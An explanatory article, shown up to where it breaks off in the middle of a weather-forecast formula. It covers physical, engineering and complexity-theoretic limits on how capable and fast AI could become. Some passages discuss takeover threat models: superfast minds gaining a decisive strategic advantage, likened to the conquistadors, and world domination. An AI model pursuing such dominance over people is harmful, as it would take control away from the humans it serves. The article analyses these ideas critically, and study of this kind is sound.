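# Physical and engineering arguments about how capable and how fast AI could become

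## What it would mean for AI to be vastly more capable, and faster

Artificial intelligence (AI) already beats people at some mental tasks and works faster than people at many more. People have long argued about whether a machine could outperform humans by large factors at every kind of thinking, how quickly it could think and act, and whether the gap would give decisive power to its owner or to the machine itself. They draw on physics, neuroscience, chip engineering, economics and military history, and they don't always mean the same thing by "superintelligent" or "faster".

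An early and influential statement of the idea was *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it uneconomical to build a machine with ordinary abilities, but guessed, without giving a calculation, that whoever could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, Good valued the ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

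Fast components alone don't make a fast mind, and Good was more careful about this than many later writers. Good thought computers would probably reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's, but concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so many things at once.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superior intellect. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. One form, a speed superintelligence, "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain) running at ten thousand times the speed of the original. It could read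 a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without a break. To such a mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, from AI Impacts, reprints an example from Bostrom's book in which a billion copies of one program synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour.

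Quality superintelligence, meaning a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter, is harder to illustrate because nobody can give an example of a thought that people are unable to have. Writers usually compare humans with less intelligent animals instead. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not faster, even if no one can pinpoint why. Making a dog think a thousand times faster would presumably not enable it to do algebra.

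In *Superintelligence 5*, her reading-group notes on the book, Katja Grace infers that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective can do at least as well. She compares one person who runs at ten times normal speed with ten ordinary people, all looking for a single fact on the internet. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the time, while the ten people find it only a little sooner than one of them would alone. A collective needs work that divides into parts, has the overhead of communication between the parts, and can't finish any single part as quickly as a fast mind could. A group's varied knowledge and approaches might still give it an advantage, though a fast mind could try those approaches one after another. Hutter doubts that adding individuals reliably increases intelligence. He grants that an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but sees no clear positive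 correlation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

Speed also has limits as a substitute for quality. Hutter writes that if a mind and its surroundings accelerate together, nothing changes except the reading on an outside clock. If only the mind accelerates, it has longer to reflect on each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own thinking time, so its decisions become better reasoned but less informed. Past some point, more reflection on the same facts may well add little. Bostrom's answer is that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all three could indirectly accomplish the same tasks. That may be right, but it leaves open how long this would take.

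### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions also differ over whom an AI must outperform. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outclasses the best human minds in nearly every field, including creative science, social skills and wisdom. This excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

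Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026) sets a more demanding standard for superintelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Because current models already exceed people in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Most writers use superintelligence broadly to mean a system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks, which rules out a program that excels only at Go or at predicting protein structures. Genewein and colleagues also require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be faster than those experts, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

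The cut-off date is needed because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, a human team could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer. The team's size also matters, since ten thousand people working for ten years put in a hundred thousand person-years, about the effort of a whole research field. A system that performed at expert level in every field, but never above it, would have more breadth than any living person and still fall short of this standard. Genewein and colleagues place such a system somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

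This definition includes speed, so a machine that took ten years to solve a problem that takes the experts ten years would not meet it, however good the solution. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a system might in principle meet the definition through speed and numbers, even if no instance were much smarter than a good scientist. Whether research can be divided up well enough for that is an empirical question.

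The Legg–Hutter score is a formal measure of intelligence that rates an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a mathematical construction that no computer can run exactly. The score gives "more intelligent" a meaning on a continuous scale with a maximum, but nobody can use it to measure where a human or a current AI system falls on that scale.

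### What digital minds gain from better hardware

A person who buys a faster computer still thinks at the old speed. A program does not have that problem, and Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power:

- Input and output get faster. Current language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- Internal processing gets faster, either because each step takes less time or because more steps run side by side.
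- Memory grows, both the long-term store and the working memory that holds whatever a mind is using at the moment. By Bostrom's account people can keep only four or five chunks of information in mind at once.
- A program can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running, or spread its parts over several machines.
- Engineers can copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause, restore or start copies as demand requires. A human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned.
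- Copies can share experience. One copy's records can train the others, and near-identical copies can pool the raw adjustments that learning makes to their networks.

In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom also says that software is far easier to edit than brains, and that copies with a common goal would avoid much of the friction in human organisations. He cautions that transferring memories directly requires a standard format, which the first brain emulations would not have.

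Brains may also have some advantages over machines. They rely heavily on analogue computation, which could in principle need less energy than digital computation. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate only through a narrow channel. On this argument, a machine with a broad channel may never need such models and so may never develop them. However, training on human writing seems to pass on at least some of those abstractions.

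Nearly all six items on the list make minds faster or more numerous. Only the larger working memory bears directly on quality, and Bostrom says only that it "might" let a mind grasp at once relationships that people have to work through step by step. The case for speed and collective superintelligence is therefore much more concrete than the case for quality superintelligence.

### Tokens, FLOP and two kinds of speed

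"Faster" can mean that one train of thought advances more quickly, or that more total work gets done per second. Knowing roughly how a language model runs helps explain why one can increase without the other.

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with its input by multiplication and addition. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of one. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and it normally produces one token for each text the model is writing. The computer adds that token to the text and runs the network again. A line of reasoning 1,000 tokens long therefore takes about 1,000 forward passes in sequence. Extra machines can't run these passes at the same time, because each pass needs the tokens from the earlier ones.

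Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two, the convention in *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026). Each parameter takes part in about one such pair per token, hence the common approximation, which *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) uses, that a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. For 10 billion parameters that is 20 billion FLOP. (Some models activate only part of their network for each token, and then only the active part counts.)

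Arithmetic is often not what takes the time. The chip must also fetch the parameters from memory for every forward pass. For the simplest case, one chip and short texts, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives this formula:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, C is its FLOP/s, and b is the batch size, the number of texts it works on together. Suppose an imaginary chip reads 4 trillion bytes and performs a quadrillion (10^15) FLOP each second, and runs a model with 10 billion parameters of two bytes each. Fetching the parameters takes 5 milliseconds, but the arithmetic to add one token to one text takes only 0.02 milliseconds, so a chip working on a single text spends almost all its time waiting for memory.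 It can use the same fetch for 250 texts without slowing any of them down. Each text then grows by 200 tokens a second, for a total of 50,000 tokens a second across the chip.

The 200 is the serial speed, the rate at which one chain of thought advances when each step depends on the one before. The 50,000 is the throughput, the total work done per second across all copies and parallel tasks. The 5 milliseconds is the latency, the time one step takes. Running a second copy of the model on a second chip doubles the throughput but does not change the serial speed. Splitting one copy across several chips raises the serial speed, but the chips have to exchange partial results in every layer of the network. Erdil shows that beyond some number of chips, the delay from those exchanges outweighs the gain, even for a customer who does not care about cost.

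A speed superintelligence needs high serial speed, while a collective one needs high throughput. A data centre may produce a billion tokens a second without containing any single mind that thinks quickly. The amount of thought per token also varies, so a model that generates tokens ten times as fast as another, but needs ten times as many to reach the same proof, takes just as long.

### Four separate claims

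Arguments about superintelligence tend to shift between four claims: that capability far above the human level is possible, that engineering can reach it, that such a system would think and act much faster than people, and that the gap would bring decisive power. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), covers most of these in a few short paragraphs. It starts from what the laws of physics permit, moves to minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and concludes that they would have a decisive advantage, with the Spanish conquistadors as the precedent. A long note makes more cautious claims. It compares transistors with neurons only to bound one aspect of what is physically possible, and it says the speed follows once people have worked out how to make computers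 do the right computations, which is most of the engineering problem.

Physics, the theory of computation and comparisons between brains bear on whether such capability is possible. They can set upper limits and show how much room there is above the human brain, but they are poor guides to particular feats. Genewein and colleagues go through limits from the speed of light to problems that no algorithm can solve, and concede that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a full human brain.

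To judge whether engineers can reach the physical limits, we need evidence about how performance has risen with computing power, how much AI speeds up AI research, and what existing systems have done in games and in paid work. Even if those limits are high, a laboratory could run out of data or money before reaching them.

Judging how fast AI could become takes two kinds of evidence, because thinking and acting have different bottlenecks. Measurements on chips show how fast a model can reason. Evidence about how fast anyone can carry out a plan comes from factories, laboratories and supply chains, where, as Genewein and colleagues note, an experiment that no simulation can replace runs in real time. Speed and capability also don't always go together. A pocket calculator is very fast but can do almost nothing, and a machine that took a month over each answer might still out-think a research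 institute.

The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position of superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve complete world domination. This requires more than the ability to do enormous harm, since an attacker could destroy a civilisation and die with it without ever dominating anyone. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, Benthall (2017) singles out the proposition that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to other intelligent systems will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Benthall objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way, which makes "sufficient" hard to test.

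The words "relative to other intelligent systems" matter at least as much. The evidence on this point comes from history and from strategic and economic models, and it concerns rivals as well as machines. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, a system that outperformed any team of experts using the tools of 2010 would have no decisive advantage if three competitors had systems nearly as good.

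## What physics allows a computer to do

Every computer uses energy, takes up space and gives off heat, whether it is made of silicon, DNA or nerve cells. Physicists can therefore calculate limits on what any computer could do without knowing how future engineers will build one. They express these limits in terms of simple steps, such as flipping or erasing a bit (a single 0 or 1), and most of the limits are far beyond what today's machines can do.

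### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains that erasing information produces heat because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it held before, some trace of the old value must survive. If the trace ends up in another readable part of the machine, the computer has only moved the bit. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, it is heat. The operation AND loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different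 pairs of inputs. The input to NOT can always be worked out from its output, so in principle a computer can perform NOT without producing heat.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer minimum, so a machine with the brain's power supply could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. According to *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020), conventional computers use around 10^8 times this minimum on each bit to be fast and reliable. That would limit a 20-watt machine to about 7 × 10^13 erasures per second.

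Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, but on Earth, cooling a computer does not lower the overall minimum, because removing the heat also takes energy. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy, but it works at -269°C, about 4 kelvins. Even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvins up to room temperature. Including that joule, the minimum energy for erasing a bit is exactly the same as at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more. Cold hardware may still be far more efficient than today's chips, since those are nowhere near the limit.

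### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit would not apply to a computer that never erased anything. This is the idea behind reversible computing, in which every step can run backwards. The Toffoli gate, a reversible version of AND, takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which are unchanged, so no information is lost.

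Landauer thought such a machine would be useless because its memory would fill up with leftover data. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that the machine could avoid this by running the computation, copying the answer, and then running the computation backwards to clear the working memory. Any program can run this way without excessive extra memory.

In most reversible designs, a circuit wastes less energy the more slowly it switches, but slow switching also gives charge more time to leak away. The best switching time balances the two losses. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) calculates that, for a circuit of this type to become 100 times more efficient, it must switch 100 times more slowly, and its engineers must improve the ratio between its leakage time and its settling time by a factor of 10,000. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) proposes avoiding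 this trade-off with a device that coasts from one state to the other under its own momentum, so it doesn't have to be pushed slowly.

However, a computer that coasts is vulnerable to noise. The classic thought experiment is a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, whose collisions carry out the logic. Earley quotes Bennett's calculation that the gravity of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would be enough to randomise the balls within a few hundred collisions. The machine could correct these errors, but only by erasing the information about what went wrong, which dissipates energy. Reversible computing can therefore probably use much less energy per operation than the Landauer limit, but not zero.

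How much reversible computing would help a large machine depends on its shape as well as its parts, because heat can leave only through the surface. If every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, total computing power can grow only in proportion to the machine's surface area A, however large its volume V. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, finds that in a reversible computer the heat per operation is proportional to the speed at which the parts run. Total heat output is then proportional to V times the speed squared. Because the surface can remove heat only in proportion to A, the maximum total computing rate is proportional to √(A × V).

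Making a computer 100 times wider in every direction raises the throughput of a conventional design by a factor of 10,000 and that of a reversible design by a factor of 100,000, but each part of the reversible machine has to run at a tenth of its former speed. Reversible computing therefore improves throughput much more than serial speed, and it suits a collective superintelligence better than a fast one.

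### Limits on speed and memory

Energy also limits how quickly anything can change. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs a minimum time to move into a state that is fully distinguishable from the old one. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, which gives

maximum flips per second = 4 × E ÷ h

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. One joule is enough for 6 × 10^33 flips per second. Landauer's limit is about energy that turns into heat, whereas this one is about energy that the computer contains and can go on using.

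Hans Bremermann reached a similar result in 1962. His limit is the energy in a computer's mass divided by Planck's constant, or 1.36 × 10^50 steps per second for each kilogram. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes that his derivation is widely disputed, and Lloyd mentions the criticism that the derivation misreads the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem has a much firmer basis and gives a limit exactly four times as high.

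That theorem does not by itself establish a speed limit for computers. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes quantum systems whose computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without bound as the computation gets longer. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit speed, and that deriving a limit also requires bounds on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals travel. Physics seems to impose both bounds, so a maximum speed probably exists, but the usual one-line derivation omits them.

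The limit on density is the work of Jacob Bekenstein. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

maximum bits = 2π × R × E ÷ (ħ × c × ln 2)

where ħ is h divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be far smaller than a proton and would hold about 4 × 10^16 bits.

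### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these limits to find the most powerful computer that could weigh one kilogram and fill one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules. If all of it went into flipping bits, the machine would perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory would hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, the capacity of a litre of radiation with that much energy and well below Bekenstein's limit.

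Nobody could build Lloyd's one-litre computer. To use all of its energy, it would have to convert its entire mass into radiation at about 590 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Its builders would have to confine that radiation to a litre and control all of it. Lloyd also calculates that, even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require energy to flow in and out of the computer at 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the total output of the Sun.

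The true limit may also be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds about a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel computation and about a billion times tighter for serial computation.

Ordinary computers fall so far short of the physical limits mainly because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their atoms and is not used for computing. They also use billions of electrons to store a bit. Small quantum computers do run at the Margolus–Levitin limit if one counts only the energy of the interactions that operate their gates, as *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) also points out.

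Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed 10^15 times a second, together they would perform 10^40 operations per second. Sandberg (2018) explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that switching faster than this involves more energy than chemical bonds can withstand, so the material starts to break up. He estimates that current computers switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly than this limit.

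Heat limits any computer that resembles today's to far lower speeds than quantum mechanics does. A machine that erases one bit per operation could not reach even 10^40 operations per second, because at room temperature it would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A one-kilogram computer that could get rid of a kilowatt of heat would manage at most 3.5 × 10^23 erasures per second.

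### Light and the size of a fast mind

No signal travels faster than light, and this limit matters more the faster a mind thinks. A microsecond would feel like a second to a mind running a million times faster than a human one, but light covers only 300 metres in a microsecond.

| Speed-up over a human | Distance light travels in one subjective second | Subjective time for light to reach the far side of the Earth |
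|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 km | 0.07 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 300 km | 67 seconds |
| 10,000 times | 30 km | 11 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times | 300 m | 18.5 hours |

Getting an answer takes twice as long as sending a one-way message. Better technology can't shorten the delay much, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light, as Sandberg notes. If a mind in London running a million times faster than a human one asked its copy in New Zealand a question over fibre, it would wait about two subjective days for the reply, even if the copy answered at once.

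A group of parts that must act as one mind can therefore be fast only if it is small. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) sets the maximum width of a unified mind at the speed of light multiplied by its coherence time, the time within which its parts must influence one another. For human coherence times of 100 to 500 milliseconds, the maximum is 30,000 to 150,000 kilometres, so a mind that thought at our speed could span the planet. A mind a million times faster would have to fit within 30 to 150 metres, roughly the size of a large building. The argument belongs to a theory of consciousness that people may well reject, but the size limit applies to any system whose parts must all exchange signals within a single step of thought.

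*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion of hypothetical minds made of swarms of machines orbiting a star or black hole. Messages would take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a star like the Sun, and days to years to cross one around a giant black hole. The participants suggested that these delays, more than the energy supply, may determine whether a swarm is one intelligence or a loose federation of many.

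Light delay limits how much of a mind's computing hardware can contribute to a quick decision, though not how much hardware it can have in total. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) extends this point to groups of agents that communicate with one another. Halving the time available reduces the volume of machinery that can take part to an eighth. A fast mind could still consult distant machines and work on something else while it waits. But a compact machine has less surface through which to lose heat, so designing for great serial speed conflicts with designing for great total computing power.

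### From physical limits to claims about AI

These physical limits apply to bits and signals. Several recent papers try to derive claims about intelligence from them, and each needs an extra assumption.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure how much a system learns about the structure of its environment per joule it uses. They show that, under certain conditions, a learner at room temperature can acquire at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits of such structure per joule of heat, which is the reciprocal of Landauer's limit. The main condition is that the learner reuses its memory. A learner supplied with blank memory can copy information into it reversibly and produce almost no heat, but energy is still needed to prepare the blank memory.

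The bound is valid but extremely loose. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which at the limit would take less than a ten-millionth of a joule to learn. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that a frontier training run uses about 3 × 10^14 joules. The measure also doesn't rank minds, since Takahashi and Hayashi say that its value depends on the chosen benchmark and that learning a lot of structure doesn't guarantee success at achieving goals.

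Sharma asks how much machine thought a civilisation could power. His formula multiplies its total power, the fraction of that power it gives to computing, and the number of operations it gets per joule. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and Sharma assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule for AI hardware in real use. All the world's energy would therefore support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s of AI. Sharma divides this by 10^16 FLOP/s per human brain, a figure he considers uncertain by at least a factor of ten either way, and gets two billion "brain-equivalents".

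He concludes that physical capacity is not the constraint, but his own central figures don't support this very well. Two billion is only about a quarter of the world's population, and reaching it would leave no energy to grow food or heat homes. At today's efficiency, energy would seriously constrain any plan to give everyone a digital mind, so his conclusion holds only if hardware becomes much more efficient.

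Physics leaves plenty of room for computers to become more efficient. One FLOP involves many bit operations, so the Landauer figure has to be converted before it can be compared with a chip. If a FLOP erased between 100 and 1,000 bits (an assumption for illustration), the ceiling would be between 3.5 × 10^17 and 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, hundreds of thousands to millions of times better than Sharma's figure for current hardware. Rapid growth could use up this room soon, though. In Sharma's fastest scenario, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows tenfold every year until 2035, a billion-fold increase. Even if the energy supply for training grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, efficiency would have to reach 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per joule, at or beyond what conventional computing at room temperature allows. His slower scenarios, in which computing power grows by a factor of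 3.5 or 4.2 a year, stay well below the ceiling.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that waste heat will stop the growth of AI within a lifetime. All the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space, and it must get hotter to radiate more. They calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years.

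The calculation applies AI's growth rate to the wrong starting point. It starts from the world's entire energy production, 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), but by the paper's own figures AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. All data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours that year, or 1.5 exajoules. Starting from there, 67 years of growth at 15% a year would add heat equal to about 0.9% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by roughly 0.6°C before any climate feedbacks, or closer to 2°C if all the power came from fossil or nuclear plants, which release extra heat when they generate electricity. The planet would reach boiling about 40 years later than the paper calculates, and only if growth never slowed. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list reasons it might slow, including energy prices and more efficient hardware.

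How much a data centre heats the Earth also depends on its energy source. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), an otherwise speculative paper, points out that solar and wind power only redirect heat that the Sun was already delivering, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. Data centres in orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but they would be hard to cool. They could lose heat to space only by radiation, so shedding one gigawatt at room temperature would take about a square kilometre of two-sided radiator.

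Heat limits how much computing the planet can support, but the limit is high. If people allowed waste heat to reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, they could use about 60 times as much energy as they do now. By Sharma's figures for today's hardware, that much power would run about 120 billion brain-equivalents, or about 15 for every person alive.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses limits of this sort to cap runaway self-improvement. A site with a gigawatt of power can't erase more than 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second at room temperature, so if progress depends on erasing bits, it can't become infinite in a finite time. This rules out the literal singularity in some growth equations, but it is much less reassuring about superintelligence, which doesn't require infinite progress. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow growth long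 before a mathematical singularity, but say that nobody knows at what point this would happen with AI.

The larger difficulty with all these conversions is that the number of operations a task needs depends on the method. Sandberg's example is the Fourier transform, a standard way to break a signal into its frequencies. The obvious method takes about N² steps for N data points, while the fast Fourier transform takes about N × log N, or roughly 50,000 times fewer for a million points. No one could have predicted that gain from the limits in this section. Physics allows machines that perform vastly more operations than today's, but these limits don't tell us how intelligent such machines could be.

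## Problems that more intelligence may not solve

Some problems may be too hard for any mind, however much computing power it has. Sceptics of superintelligence point to puzzles whose difficulty grows very rapidly with size, systems that nobody can predict far ahead, and facts that nobody can work out without observation. These limits are real, but they apply to people too, so the debate is mostly about how far above human ability they lie.

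### Problems that outgrow any computer

The fast Fourier transform turned a slow calculation into a quick one. For many other problems, nobody knows a comparable shortcut. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The obvious method is to try all 2^n settings, so each extra variable doubles the work. A computer that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more variables in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. If the work grew as n² instead, the same computer could handle a problem 1,000 times larger.

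Even Lloyd's impossible one-kilogram computer, using one operation per setting, could try every setting of a puzzle with at most about 193 variables in a year.

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems of size n that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding one is hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

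Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it. In November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a long-standing warm-up for P versus NP. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for an n × n table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of n.

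Quantum computers probably don't offer a general solution to these problems. They are much faster at some problems with a special structure, but they can't simply try all the answers at once. Another AI proof from November 2026, which Aaronson discusses in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about huge collections of random bits. Few researchers had expected such speed-ups.

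Beliefs about which problems are hard can turn out wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the work for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. Both Anthropic and OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

This overturned a basic assumption of the field but didn't make any real puzzle easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search for every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables, a number about 39,000 digits long. No computer could store a puzzle that big. Complexity theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it can be a poor guide to problems of practical size.

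### Typical cases and good-enough answers

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence, on the grounds that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen breaks the argument into steps and disputes each one. According to the argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Its rewards are then only slightly greater, and the long-term effects are small.

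The first link fails because NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every instance exactly, but most instances that arise in practice have structure that a program can exploit. Gwern cites a planning program that turned a satellite-scheduling task into a puzzle with 19.9 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds, while exhaustive search on Lloyd's computer would have stalled at about 200 variables. Programs have also found exact shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities.

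An agent can also settle for a nearly optimal answer. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing, and a delivery company may not need that improvement.

Approximation also has limits, which became much clearer in October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each condition links two variables, and the value of either determines the value the other must have to satisfy the condition. The theorem is that, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which almost all the conditions can hold together from one in which almost none can.

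This matters because many other problems inherit the difficulty. One is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The theorem implies that guaranteeing even slightly more on every network is NP-hard. Colouring problems can be just as hard. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), describes a result that Dor Minzer and two students at MIT posted a few weeks before OpenAI's. Even when three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match, finding a valid colouring is NP-hard, no matter what fixed number of extra colours is allowed.

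These results weaken the reply that an approximate answer is always good enough. But they also concern guarantees that cover every possible network, including ones built to be difficult. A program may do far better than 87.8% on an ordinary network.

The later steps in Naam's argument are weaker still. Two agents facing the same exponential growth can perform very differently if one has faster hardware or software, a difference that complexity theory deliberately ignores. A small advantage can also matter a lot in a competition. A shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes may double its profit if its margin is only a few percent. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems.

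Gwern goes a bit too far in concluding that complexity classes offer little guidance about what an agent can do. A commenter on LessWrong's *Complexity no bar to AI* replies that the classes are still a decent rule of thumb, especially for approximate answers to average cases. Sorting a list is easy, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard. If a plan depends on an exact quantum simulation of a large molecule, the complexity of that simulation is a good reason to doubt the plan, whoever made it.

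### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this sets a low limit on some skills, however intelligent the forecaster is. Their main example is weather simulations, which after about 10 days do worse than a guess based on the usual weather at that place.

Suppose that a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.01°C, that the error doubles every day, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 10°C. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) The useful length of the forecast is

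days = doubling time × log2(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

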